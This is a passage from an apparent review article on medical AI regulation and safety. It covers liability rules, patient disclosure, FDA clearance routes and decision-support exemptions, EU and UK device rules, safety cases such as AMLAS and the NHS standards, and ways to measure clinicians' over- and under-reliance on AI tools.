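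The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, courts must presume the defect exists once the patient shows that it is likely. Makers are also liable for defects caused by updates they control.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so the old rules still govern most of the tools hospitals use today.

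Even the new directive will not compensate every patient harmed by a wrong output. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no diagnostic test is perfect. If a tool's maker openly states that it misses 13% of cases, a patient whose case it misses may be unable to prove either a defect or negligence. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal that could fill this gap, in which clinicians and software companies would pay into a shared insurance scheme that covers harm related to AI. Nobody has yet shown how much each would pay, or whether companies would still have enough reason to improve a poor product.

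### What liability does to trust

Liability could make clinicians more cautious about AI, lead them to order more tests, or push them to defer to the software. The evidence is strongest for caution. Clinicians in several countries have told interviewers that they fear blame, and Aránguiz Dias and colleagues' interviewees named liability as one reason to keep AI systems under close human oversight. But these are self-reports, and they do not show how much more clinicians would use AI if the law protected them.

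A doctor who is unsure about an AI output might order another scan mainly to protect herself. Sánchez calls this kind of defensive testing plausible but untested.

Doctors have some reason to defer to AI, because mock jurors in the experiments tended to judge them more harshly for rejecting its advice. Paperwork adds to the pressure, as in Toro-Tobon's example, where the endocrinologist who overrides the tool has to document why she did not order a biopsy. No study described here has tested whether doctors follow AI more often because they fear a lawsuit. If they do, a hospital's staff could rely heavily on a tool they do not trust.

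Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, giving a reason beyond the fact that the system gave it. Asking for a reason either way would reduce the pressure to agree, though it would also take time.

### Must patients know that AI was used?

The rules differ between countries and often depend on what the AI does. The GMC's guidance, as HSJ quotes it, says that doctors should discuss innovative technologies with patients, including the alternatives and any uncertainties. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, which covers European law, says that doctors who use an unfamiliar method must explain its risks in detail. Both duties depend on the technology being new, so they may weaken if AI becomes as routine as the machines that run blood tests, which doctors do not usually discuss with patients.

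A California law in force since January 2025 requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. This exception lets human review replace disclosure, which is reasonable only if the reviewer reads the message carefully.

Recording a consultation raises a separate privacy question. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* discusses a class action against Sharp HealthCare, a California health system, in which patients allege that an AI scribe recorded their appointments without consent.

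Patients need to know about AI used in a treatment decision when it could affect what they choose. A woman deciding whether to have a thyroid biopsy would probably want to know that the software flagged possible cancer, that her doctor disagrees, and how often the software is wrong. Telling her this does not make her responsible if the decision goes wrong, because she is even less able than her doctor to check the software.

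## What does a regulator's clearance tell a clinician?

If the FDA has cleared the software that flagged a lump on a patient's thyroid scan, the endocrinologist knows that the agency compared it with an earlier product and found it at least as safe and effective. The clearance doesn't establish whether patients do better when doctors use the software, or how accurate it is at her hospital. Many other tools haven't had even this much review, because US law exempts them or the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules for them.

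### What 510(k) clearance establishes

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The company picks an earlier device that is legally on sale, known as the predicate, and argues that its own product is "substantially equivalent". The two devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that its product is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

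A company selling software that marks nodules on lung scans might test it on several hundred stored scans by comparing its marks with those of expert radiologists. This would measure the software's accuracy on those scans, but not whether patients live longer when radiologists use it. The scans may also come from hospitals quite unlike the one that buys the software. Standards can also slip when each new product is compared with an earlier one, its predicate. If each product could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still pass, the fifth product after the original could be ten points less sensitive than the original.

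A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which needs no predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that they are safe and effective. Strictly speaking, only devices with premarket approval are "FDA approved", though companies and journalists often use the phrase for devices from all three routes.

IDx-DR, which analyzes retinal photographs, received De Novo authorization in 2018 after a prospective trial in primary care. EyeArt, which also analyzes retinal photographs, received 510(k) clearance in 2020 by comparison with IDx-DR, but its maker had run a prospective trial too. So the evidence behind a 510(k) clearance isn't necessarily weak, but a buyer has to look it up.

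AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the FDA as saying that it reviews devices for overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies covered a suitable range of patients.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and 76% of them were for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A year earlier the list had 1,451 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive on the page that carries it, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

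IntuitionLabs also describes a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, by John Lin and colleagues, of the FDA's public summaries for 691 of these devices. Of the summaries, 323 (47%) did not describe a study design. Only 53 reported a prospective study and six a randomised trial, so at most 59 (9%) reported either.

These figures cover only the summaries, which leave out most of what companies submit, so some devices probably had better evidence than the public can see. The study also stops in 2023, and more than half of the devices now on the list were added later.

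Strong evidence is often published only after a product is on sale. For example, the software in the MASAI breast-screening trial was already on the market when the trial began. A clinician who wants to know whether a tool helps patients should search for trials published since its clearance and check which version of the tool each trial used.

### Software outside the device rules

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions that such software has to meet:

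- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment, or patterns of repeated measurements.
- It works with ordinary medical information about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

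The guidance and a later meeting on it, which the agency recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), include these examples:

| What the software does | FDA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warns that two drugs interact, using approved drug labelling | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Ranks treatment options for glaucoma | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
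| Gives one score for a patient's future risk of heart disease | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Names one antibiotic for the doctor to consider | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Makes those findings itself by analysing the scan | Device |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
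| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |

The middle group is the main change. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options was a device. The agency still reads the law that way, but since January 2026 it has not intended to enforce the device rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. It made the change without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. The guidance is not binding, so the FDA could reverse the change without a new law.

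The FDA also changed which condition software for time-critical decisions fails. It used to be the one about supporting a professional's judgement, and is now the one about independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the outcome is much the same, and that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA staff added to the uncertainty at the March meeting by confirming that the 24-hour heart prediction is a device, then saying that some other predictions of harm within 24 hours might not be.

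Clinicians cannot assume that the FDA has authorised every tool that counts as a medical device. The agency authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. By then, hospitals had been using the Epic Sepsis Model for years without FDA authorisation.

### Can a clinician review the basis of a recommendation?

The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the review condition by describing in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how they built it and how well it did in validation. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. Developers can meet the condition in other ways, and the FDA may ask for usability tests if it has doubts. When asked in March what such tests should look like, FDA staff had no specific recommendations.

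The condition suits software that applies a published rule. A pharmacist who sees a drug-interaction warning can check it against the drug's label in a minute. But a doctor who sees a risk score based on hundreds of variables can only read about how the developers trained and tested the model. That may help her judge whether the model suits her patients, but she can't tell whether this score is wrong.

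The FDA cites automation bias as its reason for continuing to regulate urgent software, since people rely more on automated advice under time pressure. But the experiments described earlier found plenty of automation bias without any emergency. Radiologists accepted wrong ratings of screening mammograms, and the doctors in Lahore were working through written cases. Explanations did little to help clinicians reject wrong advice. Docnotes (2026), a medical blog, agrees that clinicians should understand a recommendation, but doubts that this requirement will work well in practice because explanations vary in quality and automation bias is real.

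Another weakness is that the legal test depends on what the software is intended to enable, not on what its users do. A developer could write an excellent description that nobody reads. Developers even have an incentive to add a persuasive explanation, because software that seems to explain its output is more likely to avoid FDA review.

The condition is still reasonable as a disclosure rule. It gives developers a reason to publish validation results, and a doctor who learns that the software had no kidney results for her patient has good reason to be cautious. Sending every drug-interaction alert through the FDA would also delay useful software for little gain in safety. But the condition protects against wrong advice from a complex model only if clinicians can recognize that the advice is wrong, and in experiments they have mostly failed to do so.

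A developer could test that ability directly by giving 40 doctors 20 recommendations each, five of them wrong, with the same information and few minutes they would have in clinic. If the doctors accepted most of the wrong ones, and made more errors than colleagues working without the software, it would be hard to argue that they had independently reviewed the basis for the recommendations.

### Changes after clearance

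A company that changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance. This rule suits scanners better than software that developers want to retrain every few months. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA agree to changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. Suppose the maker of a kidney model like the one in Toronto wanted to add a second image format. Its plan might require sensitivity to stay above 90% in a test on 500 new images in that format. If the update passed, the company could send it to hospitals without another application; otherwise, it would have to leave the old version in place. The company cannot use a plan to give the device a new purpose.

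This is a sensible way to let companies fix faults quickly. It also means the FDA may have reviewed the method for testing an update but never seen the results. A hospital that validated version 2 could later be using version 5 under the same clearance, so it needs to know when each update arrives and what the company's tests found.

### Generative systems

As of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or an LLM. Yet clinicians use LLMs every day. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, and the makers of general-purpose chatbots do not usually present them as diagnostic tools. A doctor who types a case into a chatbot may therefore be using software that no device regulator has assessed for that purpose.

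An LLM built for clinicians can also fall outside the device rules. FDA staff said in March that such a model may satisfy the review condition if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. Links to the guidelines behind an answer would help the professional more than the model's written explanation, which may not give the real reasons for the answer.

Substantial equivalence is an awkward standard for LLMs because software that detects lung nodules does one task, while an LLM can answer questions about any disease and can answer the same question differently each time. In a discussion paper on generative devices, the FDA acknowledges open questions about how to regulate them but states that the paper does not propose any policy.

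### The European Union

The EU has no general exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher, and the class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The maker needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices, before it can add the CE mark and sell the product.

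The maker also has to do a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date. For software, the evaluation can rely on existing data and accuracy tests, so a CE mark does not imply a randomised trial either. The EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, the highest-risk class, so buyers of most AI software have to ask the maker for this information.

The AI Act adds further requirements. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess, or a safety component of one. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage the quality of their training data, keep logs, state the system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to assign trained staff to that oversight and monitor the system in use.

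These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed their start for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including sorting emergency patients by urgency, it has postponed the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would also move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

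The Act mentions automation bias by name, and it will require makers to enable the people who oversee a system to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The trained doctors in Lahore showed that awareness may not be enough.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's device rules, which still derive from the EU's older directives, let makers put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more of this software into higher classes. In the meantime, Great Britain also accepts products with a CE mark, so two similar tools in one hospital may have had very different levels of scrutiny. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report incidents. NHS organisations must meet separate clinical safety standards.

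AI scribes are one area where Britain requires more than the United States. NHS England's guidance says that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device, which needs at least registration in the lowest class. A GP can learn from the registration who makes the scribe and that the maker has declared it compliant, but not how often its notes omit something important.

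The MHRA has been working on harder cases in the AI Airlock, a programme it launched in 2024. Companies, the NHS and the MHRA test products together under supervision to learn what evidence the regulator should ask for. Projects have included software that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and a system for monitoring AI tools in use. Taking part does not authorise a product, so a vendor's place in the Airlock does not show that its product is safe.

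In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist who studies medical AI. Its members include clinicians, patient representatives and technology companies. It is due to recommend a new set of rules in 2026, but the existing device rules apply until ministers and the MHRA turn such advice into law.

### What buyers can find out about a model

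American hospitals are about to lose one of their main sources of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health-record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. These "source attributes" cover who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, training data, known risks and validation results, and the plan for monitoring it. The rule has affected most hospitals, because more than 96% used certified software when the government introduced the rule, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

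The federal health-IT office, again called ONC, has abolished the requirement in a rule known as HTI-5. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, as GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that companies will also no longer have to apply risk management to these tools as a condition of certification.

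ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms should be left to the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. The first point is probably true, but most commenters opposed the proposal, and some replied that the disclosures were mainly for the hospital teams that buy and monitor software. Someone on a purchasing committee has time to read about a sepsis model's training data, even if a nurse on a night shift does not.

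The argument about the FDA is weaker because, for much of the software in health records, either the device rules don't apply or the FDA does not intend to enforce them. Developers who rely on the review condition still have a reason to describe their models, but they decide for themselves whether the description is good enough, and no agency routinely checks.

Hospitals can still get the information by making it a condition of purchase. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the contract and asking for them again with every update. A large health system can insist on this more easily than a rural hospital with one possible supplier. Buyers can also read the public summaries of FDA-authorised devices, but Lin and colleagues found that about 95% of the summaries gave no demographic information about the patients.

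### What a clinician can infer

A clinician can infer from an FDA clearance that the maker has stated what the tool is for, that the agency has reviewed evidence for that use, and that the maker must report deaths and serious injuries linked to the device. Clearance is therefore a good reason to take the tool more seriously than one with no outside review, but it does not justify skipping local validation or following an output that contradicts the scan.

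The lack of a clearance is harder to interpret. The software may be a simple guideline reminder that the law exempts, a risk score that the FDA has chosen not to regulate, or a device that should have had a review but did not. The hospital should be able to tell its staff which applies.

The most useful part of a clearance to a clinician is often the statement of intended use. For example, the FDA has cleared many programs that check brain scans for bleeding, but only to move suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. An emergency doctor who rules out a bleed because the software didn't flag the scan is using it for a purpose the FDA did not clear.

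## How can a safety case account for too much or too little trust?

A hospital that buys cleared software still has to decide whether it will be safe with the hospital's own patients, staff and computer systems. It can do this by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting. Britain requires safety cases in its defence, nuclear and rail industries. In medicine, most AI tools leave the final decision to a clinician, so the people writing the case can easily count the clinician as a safeguard against the tool's errors without checking how many of them he or she catches.

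### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a breast-screening clinic wants to use software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The team writing the safety case starts with the intended use, including which women the clinic screens, which X-ray machines it has, and whether radiologists see the marks before they form their own opinion. The team then lists hazards, or potential sources of harm, such as a cancer that the software leaves unmarked. For each hazard, the team estimates how likely it is and how badly it could hurt a patient, then chooses controls to prevent it or limit the harm.

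In a safety case, a broad claim such as "the software is acceptably safe in this clinic" depends on narrower claims, such as "the software marks at least 85% of cancers", and each of those needs evidence, such as a local validation. The team also has to state its assumptions, for example that radiologists search the whole of every image, even those with no marks. If radiologists stop doing this, the argument fails even though the software works as well as before.

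Teams often draw a safety case's argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard notation for these trees that includes a symbol for claims that still lack support.

### AMLAS and SACE

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning model. NHS Digital later added *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. AMLAS has six stages, illustrated here with the mammogram software.

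| Stage | What the team has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The model's job, setting and safety requirements are clear | It marks suspicious areas for a radiologist who reads every image |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets match the safety requirements | It marks at least 85% of cancers, on images from every machine in use |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | They include enough women with dense breasts |
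| 4. Learning | The way developers trained the model suits the targets | They penalised missed cancers more heavily than false marks |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the targets on data it has not seen | It passes a test on images from another clinic |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them inside the live system | Images arrive in the right format |

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For example, if the model misses too many cancers in dense breasts, developers may need more data. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models such as image classifiers, so a hospital cannot simply apply it to an LLM that writes notes.

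*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS principles to the AI Clinician, an experimental model that suggests doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The paper defines four hazardous decisions, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors had made one of these decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 points in the records, and the original model recommended one at 20,079. After the researchers retrained the model with a penalty for such decisions, it recommended one at 18,929 points, 12% fewer than the doctors.

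The penalty covered the same four situations as the test, so the improvement is only weak evidence of how the model would handle other dangers. Some doctors may have had good reasons for their decisions that the records did not show. Festor and colleagues did not study how doctors at the bedside would respond to the model's advice.

York's other method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* presents it as the first detailed process for writing a safety case for an autonomous system. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), it has eight stages and derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. At the screening clinic, a team would analyse the X-ray machines, the network and the reading room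 as well as the model. But SACE is for systems that can make decisions without direct human control, while the mammogram software only advises a radiologist. A team using either method would have to add its own analysis of how much the radiologist relies on the software.

### The NHS standards

In England, two standards require a safety case for health software. DCB0129 applies to makers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018. Both require a process for managing clinical risk and a clinical safety officer to oversee it.

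According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, suppliers must submit a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report as evidence that they meet DCB0129. These documents must be good enough for the deploying organisation to carry out its own risk assessment. The two assessments differ because the supplier and the deploying organisation know different things. The maker of the mammogram software knows how often the software missed cancers in tests, but only the clinic knows that it plans to replace two readers with one.

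The law behind the standards is changing. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the guidance is legally required. But its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions. Powers that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a stricter duty to comply, which can also cover IT suppliers. Future versions of the standards will probably use these powers.

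NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in 2025. Participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory, but said they did not adequately cover AI or monitoring after launch and were too weakly enforced. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. Some clinicians have not heard of the rules. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) say in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that they often see well-meaning staff introduce digital tools without understanding the safety requirements.

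### A safety case for prostate cancer software

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analysed Paige Prostate, software that looks for cancer in digital images of biopsies, at one of three NHS sites trying it. A pathologist examining a slide can click a button to see whether the software has found suspicious tissue, where it is and how aggressive the cancer looks.

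A team of clinicians, AI specialists and safety engineers went through the workflow and asked what would happen if each piece of information were missing, unwanted, late or wrong. They identified eight hazards: a missed cancer on a slide, a false alarm, a delayed result, and five in which the software correctly detects cancer but marks the wrong place, draws the wrong outline or disagrees with the pathologist about the grade.

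The hospital added to the risk by removing patients' identities before sending slides to the software, because a result could then come back attached to the wrong patient. Staff dealt with this by creating a unique link for each patient's results.

The team rated a missed cancer as unlikely but potentially fatal, which made it a moderate risk on their scale. The controls included the maker's testing, training in how the software fails, extra tissue stains and an instruction that pathologists should make the final decision. That instruction makes clear who decides, but it isn't evidence of how often pathologists notice a cancer the software has missed.

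Jia and colleagues say their ratings describe the software before any pathologist intervenes, but some of the ratings depend on what pathologists do. The team considered a mark in the wrong place "negligible" because pathologists rarely rely on that mark alone. But in an earlier study, one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the software marked a benign area of the slide. The version in the NHS study also shows a map of all the suspicious tissue, which should make this mistake less likely. The team accepts that the rating would have to change if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide.

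The published argument is incomplete. Every claim at the bottom of the tree is marked "to be developed", because the evidence has to come from the wider evaluation and the local safety teams. Jia and colleagues had too little data from live use to measure how well pathologists catch errors, and they leave over-reliance and under-reliance to future work. One author worked for Paige, and another had previously worked there.

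### If the software misses 15 cancers

The mammogram software shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose it marks 85 of every 100 cancers and misses 15, and radiologists accept all the correct marks. The number of cancers that go unnoticed then depends on how many of the 15 the radiologists find themselves. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, readers working without the AI found 71% of the cancers it had missed, but when they saw its prompts, they found only 39%.

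| Assumption about the readers | Found, of the 15 | Still missed |
|---|---|---|
| They catch every error | 15 | 0 |
| They do as well as readers without AI (71%) | about 11 | about 4 |
| They do as well as readers with AI prompts (39%) | about 6 | about 9 |

The study had only ten readers and a test set enriched with AI errors, so these percentages illustrate the calculation and do not predict what would happen in a clinic.

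The readers' catch rate also determines how accurate the software has to be. If the clinic will tolerate at most eight missed cancers in 100, and readers catch 71% of the software's misses, the software can miss up to 27. If they catch 39%, it can miss only 13. Software that misses 15 would therefore pass if the team used the 71% figure for readers working alone, but fail if it used the 39% figure for readers who can see the prompts.

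Paterson and colleagues reason similarly about a self-driving car. They use the car's speed and braking distance to set a target for its stop-sign detector, which must recognise a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. A clinic would have to test its readers, just as engineers can test the brakes.

### Too little trust is also a hazard

Radiologists may not accept all 85 correct marks. If they dismissed 10% of them, they would miss another eight or nine cancers. A clinic that worried only about over-reliance might urge its radiologists to be more sceptical. If that raised the catch rate from 39% to 71%, they would find about five more cancers in 100, but they would miss about as many if it also led them to dismiss an extra 6% of the correct marks.

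False alarms make this kind of loss more likely. The original Epic Sepsis Model gave Michigan staff about seven false alerts for every true one. If staff grew tired of false alerts and acted on only half of all alerts, the share of septic patients who benefited from an alert would fall from 33% to about 16%, with no change in the model. Jia and colleagues note that Paige Prostate favours sensitivity over specificity, so it misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. They also warn that pathologists who have a low opinion of the system may ignore it when it is right.

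In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) list both too much and too little trust as hazards. They treat the clinician and the software as parts of one system, and ask what could go wrong if either takes an action wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. The 12 unsafe actions they identify include accepting a diagnosis without checking it and disregarding the AI entirely. They consider AMLAS weak on interactions between clinicians and software.

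Hagiwara and colleagues' safety rules are hard to test, however. One forbids clinicians to rely too heavily on the system but doesn't define how much is too much. They also suggest warning the doctor when two methods of explaining an output disagree. In their test on 40 skin images, two heatmap methods had an average overlap score of 0.13, and anything up to 0.4 counted as low agreement. The warning would therefore appear on almost every image, and doctors would probably learn to ignore it. They have not yet tested their design with clinicians.

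### Measuring reliance

A safety case needs claims about reliance that a test could prove wrong. Researchers have tried some of the possible measures, mostly in experiments.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often clinicians follow the tool when it is right, and when it is wrong | Under-reliance and over-reliance, separately | Yes, in experiments; the Kenyan trial came close in ordinary clinics |
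| How often they override it | A change in behaviour | Overrides are easy to count, but their use as a safety indicator is only a proposal |
| How many deliberately planted ("seeded") errors they catch | Whether they work as a safeguard | Yes, in experiments; routine checks in hospitals are only a proposal |
| How well they work without the tool | Lost skill or attention | Yes, in one before-and-after study in Poland; regular audits are only a proposal |
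| Whether results cross a limit set in advance | When to review or withdraw the tool | Some monitoring plans set limits for accuracy; limits for reliance are only a proposal |

An override rate alone can mislead. Suppose a sepsis tool raises 100 alerts on each of two wards, and 20 on each ward are correct. Nurses on the first ward override the 80 false alerts and act on the other 20. Nurses on the second ward also override 80, but choose them at random, so they dismiss correct alerts for about 16 patients with sepsis. Both wards have an override rate of 80%. Sánchez adds that a rate near zero may mean that staff accept everything uncritically, or that the tool is accurate. To tell these cases apart, a hospital has to find out which alerts were correct.

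Seeded errors would show the clinic how often its readers catch cancers that the software misses, much sooner than its own records could. If 10,000 women come for screening and 60 have cancer, software that misses 15% of cancers will miss nine. Estimating the readers' catch rate to within ten percentage points takes nearly 100 missed cancers, or more than 100,000 women. The clinic could instead take ten old mammograms with cancers that the software misses, mix them with ordinary ones, and have ten radiologists read them all in a test session that doesn't affect any patient's care. That would give 100 readings within weeks, although they would be less informative than readings of 100 different cancers.

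Jia and colleagues argue that reliance should be studied in real clinical settings because simulations do not reflect the real risk. The criticism is fair, since radiologists who know they are being tested may look harder. But records from daily work can be slow to reveal errors, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed may not come to light for years. A clinic could use seeded tests for an early warning and later check the results against its interval cancers.

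Periodically testing clinicians without the tool also checks the hospital's fallback plan. Jia and colleagues rated a delayed result as negligible because pathologists can go back to working without AI. If the pathologists' unaided performance declined, as the Polish endoscopists' did, a delayed result or withdrawal of the tool would become more dangerous.

The clinic can combine its results in one limit. If readers catch a share c of the software's misses and dismiss a share d of its correct marks, then

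missed cancers per 100 = 15 × (1 − c) + 85 × d

If the limit is eight and readers dismiss 2% of correct marks, they have to catch at least 58% of the software's misses. A lower result would trigger a review, and the clinic might bring back a second reader until it found the cause.

Someone also needs the power to act on the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that radiology departments log the AI's outputs and clinicians' responses, and give senior radiologists and safety staff the authority to restrict or suspend a tool. It warns that combined figures can hide clinically important errors. At Michigan, nurses' complaints led the hospital to pause its sepsis alerts, but staff are much less likely to complain about a tool they trust too much.

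### Paperwork and changing habits

Critics say that safety cases can become a formality. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) collects several complaints, including a lack of guidance on building good arguments, poor treatment of uncertainty, and confirmation bias. A team whose job is to argue that a tool is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

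*Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes a reply in which the Health Foundation, a British charity, says that writing a safety case exposes hidden assumptions and lets other people question them. The prostate case supports this, because any reader can see that it counts the pathologist's final decision as a control and that the evidence is still missing. But writing the assumption down doesn't make it less harmful unless someone tests it and can delay the launch. Hospitals could ask a person outside the project to look for evidence against the case. They could also require the team to say in advance which result would stop the launch, because a safety case is probably just paperwork if the team cannot name one.

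Clinicians' reliance on a tool can change after launch, so a test done beforehand may go out of date. Jia and colleagues expect that pathologists who repeatedly see the software confirm their diagnoses may gradually scrutinise it less. They therefore treat the safety case as unfinished while the tool is in use. Regular audits compare pathologists' diagnoses with the software's, and the findings are added to the hazard log.

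These tests take staff time, and nobody knows how often they are necessary. The drop in the Polish centres, whatever its cause, appeared within three months, so an annual test could come too late. A reasonable plan would be to test reliance before launch, again after three months, and whenever the software or the way staff use it changes. A clinic that goes from two readers to one should certainly repeat the test, because the second reader may have been catching cancers that both the software and the first reader missed.
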